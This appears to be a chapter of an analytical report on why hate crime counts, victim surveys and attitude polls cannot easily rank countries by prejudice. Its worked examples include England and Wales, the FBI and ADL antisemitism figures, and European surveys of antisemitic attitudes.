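The obvious test would be to run the same list experiment in several countries, but few studies have done so. Turnbull-Dugarte, López Ortega and Hunklinger, in *Do Citizens Stereotype Muslims as an Illiberal Bogeyman?*, used a pair of lists in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States to estimate how many people see Muslims as a threat to LGBT+ people. The shares were similar across the four countries, including 70% in Germany and 66% in the Netherlands. But Americans could answer "none", while the lowest answer available elsewhere was one. A German who thought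 that only Muslims were a threat would have had to answer "one" to both lists, so the method would not have detected that view.

Sample size is another obstacle. Based on the standard error that Blair and colleagues calculate, a single-list experiment with 2,000 people in each of two countries would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 16 points. Most countries next to each other in a ranking differ by much less.

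## Why hate crime and incident counts cannot be read as rates

Police records seem to avoid the problem of candour, because they count what people did and nobody has to admit to a prejudice. But an act enters a police count only if someone reports it and an officer then logs it as bias-motivated. The count is therefore a product:

recorded count = incidents × reporting rate × recording rate.

The reporting rate is the share of incidents that victims report. The recording rate is the share of reported incidents that an authority logs as bias-motivated. Suppose country A has 10,000 incidents a year, victims report half of them, and the police log 80% of those reports as bias-motivated. Country B has 20,000, but victims report only 10% and the police log 30% of those reports. Country A then records 4,000 incidents and country B records 600, although B has twice as many.

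- A's count: 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4,000
- B's count: 20,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 600

B has twice as many incidents, but A's count is almost seven times as high.

Errors of this kind may be systematic. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) surveys minorities across the Union and finds that many never report the incidents they experience. According to FRA's *Encouraging hate crime reporting* (2021), most of them think that reporting would change nothing, find the procedures too bureaucratic, or don't trust the police. If officers share the public's hostility to a minority, its members have good reason not to report, and the officers are less likely to record a bias motive. As a result, the most hostile countries could have the lowest counts.

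An analyst who knew the reporting and recording rates could divide the count by both to get the number of incidents, but rough estimates of the rates don't help much. If B's reporting rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20% and its recording rate anywhere from 15% to 60%, a count of 600 could mean 5,000 incidents or 80,000.

### Victim surveys against police figures

England and Wales has unusually good data on how many hate crimes reach the police and are recorded. Its crime survey asks a large sample of adults about crimes in the past 12 months, including those they never reported. The Home Office's *Hate crime, England and Wales, year ending March 2025* (2025) uses interviews from April 2022 to March 2025 to estimate that there were 176,000 hate crimes a year, of which 44%, or about 77,000, came to the attention of the police. But the police recorded 137,550 hate crimes in the year to March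 2025, which would mean they recorded 178% of the hate crimes that came to their attention.

The recording rate comes out above 100%, which is impossible, because the two sources cover different events. Public order offences, such as shouting abuse in the street, make up 52% of the police figure, and the survey misses many of them because they often have no identifiable victim. The police also count crimes against children and institutions, while the survey covers only people aged 16 or over in private households. Without public order offences, the police figure falls to about 66,000, or 85% of the number the survey implies. That recording rate is believable but crude, because the other differences remain.

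The two sources even disagree about which religious group is worse off.

| | Police: religious hate crimes per 10,000 people | Survey: adults who were victims of religious hate crime |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | 106 | 0.4% |
| Muslims | 12 | 0.8% |

Jews are about nine times as likely as Muslims to be targets according to the police count, but half as likely according to the survey. The survey's figure for Jews is very unreliable. Jews are about 0.5% of the population, so a sample of some 93,500 adults would include only about 400 of them, and the 0.4% counted as victims would be fewer than two people. The figure for Muslims is more reliable because it is based on perhaps 6,000 people. It amounts to 80 victims per 10,000 adults, several times the police rate.

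Some of the missing anti-Muslim crimes are probably in the police figures for race. Officers can flag an offence as both racial and religious, but the Home Office estimates that they recorded more than one motive for only 5% of hate crimes. By contrast, the police rate for Jews includes vandalism of synagogues and public order offences, which the survey mostly leaves out.

The gap in police figures persists in the latest release, for the year to March 2026. The Jewish Chronicle's *Jews nine times likelier to face hate crimes than Muslims* (2026) gives rates of 116.5 per 10,000 for Jews and 13.3 for Muslims. Jews may well face the higher risk, but these data can't establish that it is nine times as high.

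Victim surveys could in principle be a better basis for comparing countries than police counts, because they include unreported crimes. The United States also has one, the National Crime Victimization Survey, whereas the FBI's figures contain only what police forces send in. But hate crime is rare, so such surveys need large, expensive samples. Only 0.3% of adults in England and Wales were victims in a year, so an ordinary survey of 1,000 people would find about three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a rate of 0.3% in one country and 0.6% in another, researchers would need to interview about 7,800 people in each. Respondents in both countries would also have to understand the questions in the same way and judge an offender's motive by the same standard.

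### How changes in police practice move national totals

Police-recorded hate crime in England and Wales, excluding London's Metropolitan Police, rose from 31,844 offences in the year to March 2013 to 128,485 in the year to March 2022. Over roughly the same period, the survey estimate of hate crime fell from 222,000 incidents a year to below 200,000. The Home Office thinks better recording drove the rise in the police figures. A 2014 inspection found that forces were failing to record a third of the violent crimes people reported.

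The inspectors estimate that the police recorded 66.9% of reported violent crimes in 2014 and 93.6% in 2023–25. That improvement would raise the count of violent hate crimes by 40%, but the total quadrupled. The Home Office believes that the recording of public order offences improved similarly, and that officers became better at recognising hate crimes. Recognition is a separate step because an officer can record an assault properly without flagging it as a hate crime. More victims may also have come forward. The survey gives no sign that hate crime itself quadrupled.

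A change of software can have a similar effect. Until February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's system could hold several offences in one report, and if an officer flagged one as a hate crime, the system flagged them all. The new system records each offence separately, so the count dropped. The Home Office therefore left the force out of its trends, but readers can easily work out the size of the drop by subtraction, using the total of 140,561 for the year to March 2024 in *Victims of racial and religious hate crime*, a government statistics page.

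| Year to March | Metropolitan Police | All other forces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27,395 | 113,166 | 140,561 |
| 2025 | 21,560 | 115,990 | 137,550 |
| 2026 | 22,868 | 123,957 | 146,825 |

In the year to March 2025, recorded hate crimes fell by 21% at the Metropolitan Police, which had changed its crime-recording software, and rose by 2% across the other forces. The national total therefore fell by 2%, which a reader unaware of the software change could mistake for a decline in hate crime.

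The following year's rise of 7% is more credible. It is about the same with or without London, which by then had used the new system for two full years. Tell MAMA, a British group that records anti-Muslim incidents, reports in *Record levels of racial and religious hate crimes in England and Wales* (2026) that the Home Office acknowledged the increase may be genuine, because violent and public order offences in general had not risen in the same way. This comparison is a sensible check, since better recording should raise all these offences together. However, it would not detect officers becoming readier to flag an offence as a hate crime, because that raises only the hate crime figure.

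Other police forces also change their reporting rules. In early 2026, New York's police stopped reporting hate crimes that were still under investigation, according to a news report cited by Tel Aviv University (2026). A lower figure after that date doesn't necessarily mean fewer crimes.

### What governments send to the OSCE

The closest thing to an international table of hate crime is the set of figures that the OSCE's Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) collects from the OSCE's 57 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. Its *2025 Hate Crime Report* shows how incomplete these figures are.

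| What states did for 2025 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Submitted any hate crime information | 45 |
| Provided statistics | 40 |
| Provided police statistics broken down by bias motive | 30 |
| Did not meet the basic commitment to collect and report data | 12 |

A ranking of antisemitic or anti-Muslim crime could cover at most 30 of the 57 OSCE states in 2025. In the previous year, 47 states submitted information and 42 provided statistics, according to ODIHR's *2024 Hate Crime Report*. A state that sends no data drops out of the ranking, or appears the most tolerant if someone reads the blank as a zero.

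Even the 30 breakdowns by motive aren't comparable. Police often record only the motives that national law lists, and only one motive per incident. If a man attacks a woman in a hijab and shouts about immigrants, one country may count a racist crime and another an anti-Muslim one. Some countries use a broad category such as "religion", which doesn't show which group the offender targeted.

ODIHR warns against using its figures to rank countries. ODIHR's *Our methodology* states that a higher national figure may reflect only "a broader definition of hate crimes or a more effective system for recording data". Elsewhere, ODIHR writes that year-to-year changes "say more about recording methodologies than the actual prevalence" of hate crime.

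England and Wales and the United States show how far apart two official counts can be.

| | England and Wales, year to March 2026 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hate crime offences | 146,825 | 13,026 |
| Population | about 62 million | 326 million (areas that took part) |
| Offences per 10,000 residents | 23.7 | 0.4 |

The American figures are from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). If the counts could be read as rates, hate crime would be almost 60 times as common in England and Wales as in the United States. Leaving out public order offences, which make up 53% of the English and Welsh total, only reduces the ratio to about 28.

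Different definitions probably explain much of the rest. In England and Wales, an offence counts as a hate crime if the victim or anyone else perceives it as motivated by hostility to a person's race, religion, sexual orientation, disability or transgender identity. The FBI's *Hate Crime Statistics* covers crimes "motivated in whole or in part by a bias", and its list of motives includes gender, which the list for England and Wales does not. The FBI's list has also grown. According to *Hate Crime Statistics, 2024*, police forces could not report a crime as anti-Sikh or anti-Hindu until 2015, so the absence of such crimes from earlier figures does not show that none occurred.

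American police forces also differ in how diligently they report. In 2025, 85.9% of the agencies enrolled in the FBI's programme took part, covering 95.3% of its population, but a single report in the year was enough to count as taking part. An agency can also file a "Zero Report" stating that no hate crimes occurred in its area. This helps the FBI to tell which agencies had no hate crimes to report and which failed to report, but it doesn't show whether officers ask about motive. Alabama and Wyoming reported no hate crimes in 2018, as Pink noted in *Jews Were Victims Of More Than Half Of All Religious Hate Crimes*, but those zeros are poor evidence that either state was free of prejudice.

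Even within the United Kingdom, official figures count different things. England and Wales counts offences. Northern Ireland publishes figures for hate incidents as well as crimes, and recorded 2,367 race incidents in the year to March 2026, according to NISRA's *Increased levels of race hate incidents recorded by police* (2026). The latest Scottish series counts charges, and there were 7,115 in 2025–26 (Scottish Legal News' *Hate crime surges 17 per cent to new high*).

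Scotland's hate crime charges cannot be soundly compared with either the offences or the charges recorded in England and Wales. Scotland, with about 5.5 million people, had 13 charges per 10,000 residents, while England and Wales had 23.7 offences per 10,000. Only about 8% of English and Welsh hate crimes had led to a charge or summons by the time the Home Office extracted its data, which is fewer than 2 per 10,000 residents. Scotland therefore looks far better when its charges are compared with offences, and far worse when they are compared with charges. Scottish police report charges to a prosecutor, who then decides whether to take the case to court, so a charge there does not mark the same stage as a charge in England.

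ODIHR's separate count of incidents reported by civil society groups and other bodies fell from 12,714 in 2024 to 11,318 in 2025. Fewer groups sent reports in 2025 (103, covering 51 states) than in 2024, and ODIHR mentions funding cuts, so the fall may have little to do with the number of attacks. A country with a well-funded monitoring group will tend to have more recorded incidents than one whose government has closed such groups down.

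### Why the ADL and the FBI get different totals

Community groups and police forces can get very different figures for the same country and year. The ADL, the Jewish organisation behind the index of antisemitic attitudes, also counts antisemitic incidents in the United States. Its *Audit of Antisemitic Incidents 2025* reports 6,274 incidents in 2025, down from 9,354 in 2024. The FBI reported 1,528 anti-Jewish hate crime incidents in 2025 and 1,938 in 2024.

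The ADL's *2025 Marked Third-Highest Year on Record for Anti-Jewish Hate Crimes, FBI Reports* (2026) breaks down the FBI's 2025 figure by offence. The 1,528 incidents involved 1,685 offences, because one incident can include several. Set against the ADL's own categories, they look like this:

| Category | ADL incidents | FBI offences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment (FBI: intimidation) | 4,003 | 505 | 3,498 |
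| Vandalism | 2,068 | 920 | 1,148 |
| Assault | 203 | 162 | 41 |
| Other, including three killings | – | 98 | −98 |
| Total | 6,274 | 1,685 | 4,589 |

Harassment accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. The ADL counts both criminal and non-criminal acts, and American law protects most hateful speech. If someone hands out neo-Nazi leaflets or shouts a slur from a car, the police may have no crime to record.

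Most vandalism is a crime, so the gap in vandalism counts probably has more to do with reporting and recording. The ADL collects reports from victims, the media and partner organisations as well as from the police. When a pupil scratches a swastika into a desk, the school may deal with it without calling the police. The ADL counted 825 incidents of all kinds at non-Jewish schools.

The ADL counts assaults by incident, while the FBI records one for each victim, so the two totals look closer than they are. The ADL's 203 incidents had at least 300 victims, and the fairer comparison is with the FBI's 165 (162 assaults and three killings). The ADL's broader definition of an incident can't explain that gap, because an assault is a crime whoever counts it. Some victims may not have gone to the police, and officers may have recorded other assaults without a bias motive.

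Local figures differ just as much between sources. The ADL counted 64 incidents in the city of Denver in 2025, while Tel Aviv University cites Denver police figures of 13 reported antisemitic attacks. In California, the ADL's total fell by 39% to 817, mainly because bomb threats dropped from 192 to 5. The California Department of Justice's *Hate Crime in California 2025* (2026) shows that anti-Jewish hate crime events fell by only 7%, from 310 to 289.

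Counts of bomb threats don't measure how many people are hostile, because a single hoaxer can send hundreds. The ADL recorded 627 threats against Jewish institutions in the United States in 2024 and 59 in 2025. A fall of that size could follow from a few arrests.

### The dispute over anti-Israel speech

Critics of the ADL argue that its criteria are too broad because they include some hostility to Israel or Zionism. The ADL says it is careful not to conflate general criticism of Israel with antisemitism, but it does treat the vilification of Zionism as antisemitic. Some Jews, including critics of Zionism, disagree. Aryeh Tuchman, who used to lead the ADL centre that produces the audit, attributes the ADL's approach to a "genuine concern" that anti-Zionism endangers American Jews (Crary 2026, *Campus antisemitism really was that bad, and it peaked in 2024*). He now works for the Nexus Project,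 which favours a more nuanced definition, and he wants room for several approaches.

The ADL's count of antisemitic incidents depends heavily on whether it includes those related to Israel or Zionism. The ADL counted 2,847 of these in 2025, according to San Diego Jewish World's *ADL reports decline overall in antisemitic incidents*. In 2024 it counted about 5,400, or 58% of the total.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
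|---|---|---|---|
| Related to Israel or Zionism | about 5,425 | 2,847 | −48% |
| All other incidents | about 3,929 | 3,427 | −13% |
| Total | 9,354 | 6,274 | −33% |

About 84% of the fall in the ADL's count from 2024 to 2025 came from incidents related to Israel or Zionism. A reader who rejects the ADL's view of anti-Zionism would therefore count far fewer incidents in 2024 and see a much smaller fall in 2025.

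No side would want to exclude the whole first row, though, because it covers acts ranging from chants at rallies to violence against people the attacker believed supported Israel. In seven of the 32 assaults with a deadly weapon in 2025, the ADL found that the attacker chose victims for their real or perceived support for Israel. So a narrower definition would give a total between 3,427 and 6,274.

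Even the lower figure is more than twice the FBI's 1,528 incidents. The dispute over which Israel-related incidents to count can explain at most 60% of the gap between the two counts. The rest comes from acts that are not crimes and from crimes that never reached the FBI's files. The dispute would affect an international comparison more, because community groups in different countries would need to count the same kinds of incidents, and demonstrations about Israel are much more common in some countries than others.

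### Residents or members of the targeted group

An analyst can turn a count into a rate by dividing it by the whole population or by the number of people in the targeted group. In the latest figures for England and Wales, the police recorded 5,132 religious hate crimes against Muslims and 3,162 against Jews. Anti-Muslim crime is more common per resident, but anti-Jewish crime is almost nine times as common per member of the targeted group, because there are about 14 times as many Muslims as Jews.

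Suppose two countries each have 10 million people and perfect records of antisemitic incidents. Country M has 10,000 Jews and 100 incidents a year. Country N has 500,000 Jews and 1,000 incidents a year.

| | Country M | Country N |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 10,000 residents | 0.1 | 1 |
| Incidents per 10,000 Jews | 100 | 20 |

N is ten times worse by the first measure, and M is five times worse by the second. Incidents per 10,000 Jews is the right measure of the danger a Jewish person faces, but the right measure of the population's prejudice depends on how incidents come about.

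Some incidents happen because a hostile person meets a member of the group, for example on a bus. If meetings happen at random, a group with twice as many members will suffer twice as many attacks from equally hostile neighbours, so the rate per member is the better guide to hostility. But people can send threats to a synagogue or deface a memorial however few Jews live nearby, and for those incidents the rate per resident is the better guide. Real counts mix the two kinds. In the ADL's audit, 1,129 of the 6,274 incidents took place at Jewish institutions.

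Neither rate can measure prejudice against a group that is absent from the country. For example, the police will never record a crime against the Piresians, a group invented for a survey, however many Hungarians would turn them away.

The population figure can also be a poor match for the count. The Home Office classifies offences by the religion the offender targeted but takes populations from the 2021 census, in which people stated their own religion. If someone attacks a Sikh he mistakes for a Muslim, the offence adds to the rate for Muslims. The Home Office also warns that its "other religion" category, with 18 crimes per 10,000 people, may not match the 43 religions the census groups under that heading.

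Dividing by the size of the targeted group doesn't make two countries' police figures comparable. The United States has some 6.8 million Jews, so the FBI's 1,685 offences come to 2.5 per 10,000 Jews, compared with 116.5 in England and Wales. Even the ADL's much broader count gives only 9. The police rate in England and Wales is 47 times the American one for anti-Jewish crime and almost 60 times for all hate crime. Since the two ratios are similar, most of the difference probably comes from how the two countries define and record hate crime in general, rather than from how Britons and Americans feel about Jews.

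### What the counts are good for

Counts are most informative about sudden changes within one system. In England and Wales, the police recorded 10,097 racially or religiously aggravated offences in August 2024, the highest monthly figure on record, after the murders in Southport at the end of July led to disorder in several English towns. All 44 forces recorded more such offences than in the previous August, and 27 had their highest month ever. Equivalent offences without a racial or religious element did not spike, and 44 forces would not all have changed their recording rules for a single month. The rise was real, but its size is less certain because victims may also have been readier to report abuse while the riots were in the news.

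Statisticians can remove some distortions from year-on-year trends. The FBI compares only agencies that sent in data for the same six or more months in both years. On that basis, reported hate crime incidents fell by 7.0% between 2024 and 2025, almost the same as the 6.8% fall in the raw total, so changes in which agencies took part didn't cause the decline. Victims may still have become less willing to report, or those agencies may have changed how they identified bias.

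Counts also depend on when the data are retrieved. JNS (2026) gives 2,095 anti-Jewish hate crimes for 2024 from FBI data, compared with 1,938 in the FBI's annual release. Late submissions probably explain much of the difference, since the JNS total for all hate crimes is also higher. The FBI's data for 2026 covered about 90% of the country for January to March but only 21% for August, so a monthly chart drawn that autumn would have shown hate crime falling sharply over the summer.

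Small counts also vary by chance. If incidents happen independently, a count of *n* typically varies by about √*n* even when nothing has changed, and the difference between two years varies by more. In Austin, Texas, the police recorded 15 anti-Jewish hate crimes in 2024 and 9 in 2025. The difference of 6 is not much larger than the 5 or so that chance would typically produce. Denver's fall from 31 to 13 is harder to attribute to chance. National totals for small countries often have the same problem as Austin's, and it is worse when one offender is responsible for many incidents.

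Counts are useful within a country even if another country would have counted the same acts differently. The Home Office considers its figures a good measure of the demand that hate crime places on the police. A police chief can use such counts to decide where to send officers, and a synagogue or mosque can use them to plan its security.

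## How the ranking changes with the measure

In surveys, about four in ten people in Hungary and one in ten or fewer in Britain hold antisemitic views, yet monitors record few attacks on Jews in Hungary and far more in Britain. The ranking of the two countries therefore reverses when it is based on violence instead of attitudes. Antisemitism in Europe is a good case for studying such reversals because researchers have measured it in several ways in the same countries.

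### Beliefs about Jews

The largest survey of attitudes to Jews is the ADL Global 100, which began in 2014. Its index is now the share of people who call at least 6 of 11 statements about Jews "definitely true" or "probably true". ADL (2025) published the latest results in January 2025, based on a survey of more than 58,000 adults in 103 countries and territories. Pollsters surveyed them by telephone, in person and online, in 82 languages, according to Ipsos' *Antisemitic attitudes are widespread globally* (2025). Ipsos ran the fieldwork everywhere except the Middle East and North Africa, where other firms ran it.

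Worldwide, 46% of adults reached the cut-off. The share ranged from 17% in Western Europe to 76% in the Middle East and North Africa by region, and from 5% in Sweden to 97% in Kuwait and in the West Bank and Gaza by country or territory. The world figure weights each country by its adult population, so it depends heavily on a few large countries. China has roughly a quarter of the adults covered, and its share of 58% accounts for about 14 of the 46 percentage points.

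Over a decade, the share of adults with antisemitic attitudes rose from 26% to 46%, and the number rose from about 1.1 billion to 2.2 billion. The number grew faster because the world's adult population also grew. News reports said that antisemitic attitudes had doubled, which is true of the number but not the share.

The index measures some kinds of antisemitism better than others. Kovács and Fischer point out that six of the 11 statements concern alleged Jewish influence over finance, business, the media, global affairs, the American government and the outbreak of wars. The other five are that Jews are more loyal to Israel than to their own country, think they are better than other people, care only about their own kind, talk too much about the Holocaust, and are hated because of how they behave. With a cut-off of six, someone who accepts all six statements about influence and no others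 counts as antisemitic, but someone who accepts all five of the others and none about influence does not.

Results for single statements can differ greatly from the index. In Belgium, 61% accepted the statement about loyalty to Israel and 40% thought Jews had too much control over the media and global affairs, according to *Antisemitic attitudes have doubled over a decade, survey finds* (Schickler, 2025). Only 30% reached the index's cut-off.

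Some scores have changed so much between survey rounds that they may not be comparable. In 2023, 26% of Russians reached the cut-off, fewer than in Hungary (37%) or Poland (35%), as All Israel News reported. In the 2024 fieldwork the Russian figure was 62%, the highest in Eastern Europe, according to Rosenberg (2025), *Statement of Former Amb. Marina Rosenberg*. Russian opinion may have hardened after the Gaza war began in October 2023. But the answer options had also changed (earlier rounds offered only "probably true" and "probably false"), and the war in Ukraine repeatedly interrupted the interviews in Russia.

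In Greece the score instead fell from 67% in an earlier round to 50%. If the new options made agreement easier everywhere, the Greek score should have risen too, so the options can't explain both changes.

The ranking also depends on which countries are polled. In 2023 the magazine Hungarian Conservative objected that the ADL's figure would make Hungary the most antisemitic country in Europe. The ADL had polled only ten countries that year, not including Greece, so its figure could not show that Hungary ranked first in Europe.

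The ADL doesn't claim that the index captures everything, and it also looks at incidents, polls of Jewish communities and government policies. It warns that data from earlier rounds may not meet its current standards. The warning is fair, but it casts doubt on the headline comparison to 2014.

Sweden's result most needs explaining, because the country scored 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2024 although attacks on Jews occur there. Marina Rosenberg, the ADL's head of international affairs, attributes incidents in low-scoring countries to "an emboldened small, vocal and violent minority". This is plausible, since 5% of Swedish adults is about 400,000 people, and a few dozen of them could commit every attack in the country. It is also possible that many Swedes hide their views from interviewers.

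### Feelings as well as beliefs

A second survey, by Kovács and Fischer, allows a partial check. Ipsos and a Hungarian firm, Inspira, questioned about 1,000 people in each of 16 countries for it in 2019–20. Kovács and Fischer measured beliefs with ten statements about Jews, and feelings with three questions: whether people had negative feelings about Jews, where they put Jews on a nine-point scale of liking, and whether a Jewish neighbour would make them uncomfortable.

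Each of the ten belief statements earns from one to five points, and anyone with at least 25 of the 50 possible points counts as at least moderately antisemitic. This includes someone who answers "neither agree nor disagree" to all ten, which gives 30 points. Countries where people favour the midpoint will therefore look worse on beliefs than they should.

Combining beliefs with feelings removes much of this problem, because a person with moderate belief scores and no hostile feelings is then not counted as antisemitic. On the combined index, 20% of people in the 16 countries were antisemitic. Greece had the highest share at 48%, followed by Poland and Hungary at 42%. The share was between 3% and 6% in Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

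Which country comes out worst depends on the question, even within this one survey.

| | Poland | Greece | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept stereotypes about Jews, at least moderately | 68% | 65% | 59% |
| Have negative feelings about Jews | 23% | 36% | 27% |
| Would be uncomfortable with a Jewish neighbour | 31% | 36% | 25% |
| Average liking for Jews (1 = negative, 9 = positive) | 4.89 | 4.70 | 4.56 |

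Poland ranks worst on stereotypes, Greece on negative feelings and on neighbours, and Hungary on liking. Most of the Poles in the top row (54 of the 68 points) were only moderately antisemitic, so the midpoint problem may account for some of Poland's lead on stereotypes.

Kovács and Fischer compared their combined index with the ADL's average scores for 2014–19 and found similar results everywhere except Greece. Hungary, for example, scored 41% with the ADL and 42% with them. Greece scored 68% with the ADL and 48% with them, but the ADL's 2024 figure for Greece is 50%. The Czech Republic differed by less, scoring 23% with the ADL and 36% with them. Few Czechs held strong stereotypes, but many disliked Jews, which the ADL index doesn't capture because it asks only about beliefs. Kovács and Fischer suspect that this dislike is part of a general dislike of outsiders, since Czechs were the most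 xenophobic of the 16 nations.

This agreement is useful evidence because the two surveys used different statements and answer scales. The nine-point liking scale has no statement to agree with, so a habit of agreeing can't explain why Hungarians score two points lower on it than the Dutch. A 2019 Pew Research Center survey, which asked whether people had a favourable view of Jews, gave much the same order for the 12 countries that Kovács and Fischer also covered. All three surveys could still be wrong in the same way if people in some countries are more reluctant than others to admit hostility.

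Kovács and Fischer tried to detect that reluctance with statements that people may consider more acceptable, such as that Jews exploit the Holocaust or that Israelis behave like Nazis towards the Palestinians. They use the term "latent" antisemites for people who score as antisemitic on both the Holocaust and the Israel statements but not on the combined index. Adding this group raises Austria's share from 31% to 56% and Poland's from 42% to 66%.

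Whether that is a better estimate depends on what the answers mean. Kovács and Fischer concede that some people who want less talk of the Holocaust may feel uneasy about their own country's guilt rather than hostile to Jews. Some people will also choose the harshest statement about Israel because they are angry about the war.

### Violence against Jews

The same study compares attitudes with the major violent incidents that the Kantor Center at Tel Aviv University recorded in 2018 and 2019. The United Kingdom had 190, France and Germany 76 each, Belgium 25, Greece 13 and Hungary 5. Kovács and Fischer conclude that violence and prejudice are "essentially unrelated".

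Their explanation is that attacks depend on a small, determined minority. If 3–6% of British adults are antisemitic, that is at least 1.6 million people. Even if a different one of them had committed each of the 190 incidents, at most about one in 8,000 antisemitic adults would have taken part. In Hungary, the five incidents would involve about one in 670,000 of the country's 3.4 million antisemitic adults. The number of attacks therefore mostly reflects the behaviour of a few people and is almost no guide to the rest.

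But the chart behind their conclusion uses raw counts, and countries have very different numbers of Jews. Britain has roughly 300,000, so its 190 incidents come to about 6 per 10,000 Jews. Greece has only about 5,000, so its 13 incidents come to about 26 per 10,000. Greece, which has the most hostile attitudes, therefore also has a higher rate of violence than Britain. The Greek rate may exaggerate the danger to Greek Jews if many of the 13 incidents were attacks on memorials.

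Hungary remains an exception on either basis. Cohen's *The case of Hungary* puts its Jewish community at about 100,000, so the rate is 0.5 per 10,000. Poor recording could explain a low count, but Hungarian Jews' own experience suggests that violence there really is rare. The Jewish Chronicle's *Hate speech against Jews rises in Hungary* reports on a study for Mazsihisz, the country's largest Jewish religious federation, which found that Hungarian Jews feared physical attack less than Jews in western Europe did. The study also found Holocaust denial far more common in Hungary than in western Europe.

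Kovács and Fischer reject the size of the Muslim population as an explanation for the number of attacks, though some commentators attribute the violence in western Europe to Muslim immigration. Poland has almost no Muslims and the Netherlands has about 880,000, yet each had 20 major incidents. Austria, Italy, Spain and Sweden also have large Muslim populations and had few such incidents. Kovács and Fischer did find antisemitism more common among Muslims than among other respondents, though less common than among Greeks, Poles or Hungarians as a whole.

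Counts that also include threats and abuse produce another ranking. The J7 Task Force, an alliance of Jewish organisations from seven countries, compared the number of incidents in 2023 with the size of each country's Jewish population. Germany's rate was about ten times France's and nearly three times Britain's. Yet the Kantor Center's counts of major violence were identical for France and Germany, and surveys find antisemitic attitudes about equally common in both.

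Official figures are not comparable between countries either. The latest annual totals that FRA compiled include 6,236 "politically motivated crimes with an antisemitic motive" in Germany, 1,570 "actions and threats" in France and 4 "incidents" in Greece. A ranking by these totals would make Greece, which had the highest score in Kovács and Fischer's survey, one of the least antisemitic countries in Europe.

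### Whether people see a problem

News reports can easily turn one question in the European Commission's *Perceptions of Antisemitism* (2026, Special Eurobarometer 570) into a ranking. In November 2025, interviewers asked 26,453 people in the 27 EU countries whether they thought antisemitism was a problem in their country, and 55% said yes. The share was highest in France (74%), Italy (73%) and Sweden (73%), and lowest in Estonia (9%), Finland (16%) and Latvia (19%).

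Asking whether antisemitism is a problem doesn't measure the respondent's own prejudice, and prejudiced people may even be less likely to say yes. Someone who wants Jews to leave the country has less reason to call antisemitism a problem than someone who cares about Jewish neighbours. A "yes" requires that antisemitism exists, that the respondent has heard about it and that he minds it.

Contact with Jews is a plausible explanation for some of the gaps between countries, but not all of them. Among people with Jewish friends or acquaintances, 67% saw a problem, compared with 52% of others. In France 41% of people know someone Jewish, compared with 4% in Poland. If contact were all that mattered, about 58% of people in France and 53% in Poland would see a problem, a gap of only five or six points. Estonia is a clearer counterexample, because 32% of Estonians know someone Jewish but only 9%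 see a problem.

News coverage probably matters more. The share of Irish people who saw antisemitism as a problem rose from 21% to 41% between 2018 and 2025, which moved Ireland up to tenth in the EU, according to the Irish Examiner's *40% of Irish people believe antisemitism is a problem*. The share who thought antisemitism had grown over the previous five years rose from 14% to 47%. This period included the war in Gaza and constant argument about it, so concern could have doubled without any change in how many Irish people dislike Jews.

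Concern about antisemitism can also fall while antisemitic attitudes barely change. In Sweden, concern dropped from 81% to 73%, and the share who called antisemitism a "very important" problem dropped from 37% to 20%, but the country's ADL score hardly changed.

Public concern does not reliably follow Jewish experience either. According to JNS's *Most Europeans say Israel affects views of Jews*, Spain's Jews reported a massive increase in hatred, but only 33% of Spaniards saw it as a problem, a smaller share than in Hungary, Croatia or Lithuania, where incidents are rare.

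### What Jews themselves report

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) surveys Jews directly. Almost 8,000 people aged 16 or over took part in its latest survey, which ran online from January to June 2023 in 13 countries that are home to about 96% of the EU's Jews. Of respondents, 80% thought antisemitism in their country had grown over the previous five years, and 90% had come across it online in the past year (FRA, 2024). The survey ended before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and some Jewish organisations have since reported increases of more than 400% in antisemitic incidents.

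The survey of Jews in 13 countries is the best evidence of what they live with, but it is weaker as a way to rank countries by prejudice. No country keeps a list of Jews to sample from at random, so the survey depends on volunteers, who may be more religious or more involved in community life in one country than in another. People who wear a kippah or go to synagogue are easier to target. If Jews in a hostile country hide who they are, fewer strangers will abuse them, and the survey will find less harassment there. The survey also leaves out Greece and Cyprus because few Jews live in either, though they had the highest ADL scores in Western Europe in 2024.

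Jews can also perceive more antisemitism while public attitudes stay the same or improve. The ADL's score fell from 27% to 17% in France between 2014 and 2019, and from 27% to 15% in Germany, but Jews across Europe reported rising antisemitism. Kovács and Fischer cite the demographer Sergio DellaPergola's argument that perceptions depend on the number of perpetrators multiplied by the number of people exposed to them. Suppose 100 people each shout an insult that one person hears. If the same 100 people post their insults online and 1,000 people read each one, exposure grows a thousandfold, although the number of antisemites is the same.

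### Six countries side by side

The table compares six EU countries on the measures that have figures for all six. The attitude scores come from 2014–19 and 2019–20, close to when the incidents took place.

| | Agree with at least 6 of 11 statements (ADL average) | Combined index of beliefs and feelings | Major violent incidents, 2018–19 | See antisemitism as a problem, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
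| Hungary | 41% | 42% | 5 | 34–50% |
| Spain | 29% | 15–19% | 4 | 33% |
| Latvia | 28% | 15–19% | 0 | 19% |
| France | 19% | 15–19% | 76 | 74% |
| Germany | 17% | 15–19% | 76 | 71–73% |
| Sweden | 4% | 3–6% | 9 | 73% |

Spain and Latvia score about ten points above France and Germany on the ADL index, but all four are close together on the combined index, probably because the ADL counts only beliefs. Only 5% of Latvians said they had negative feelings about Jews, which means many Latvians who accept stereotypes are not counted once feelings are included. The same may be true of Spain.

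Hungary ranks first on attitudes but fourth on violence, because very few of its many prejudiced people attack anyone. The prejudiced minority in France and Germany is more violent, and France also has a much larger Jewish population to target.

Sweden has the least antisemitic prejudice but nearly the most concern about it. Swedes hear about attacks, most Swedes dislike antisemitism, and 41% know someone Jewish. Latvia has had no major incidents, and the public there sees little to worry about, although more Latvians than Swedes hold antisemitic beliefs.

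In these six countries, concern follows violence much more closely than attitudes. France and Germany are high on both violence and concern, while Hungary, Spain and Latvia are low on violence and lower on concern. Italy, which is not in the table, does not fit this pattern. It had only five major incidents, but 73% of Italians see a problem, up from 58% in 2018.

### Race: what people say and what employers do

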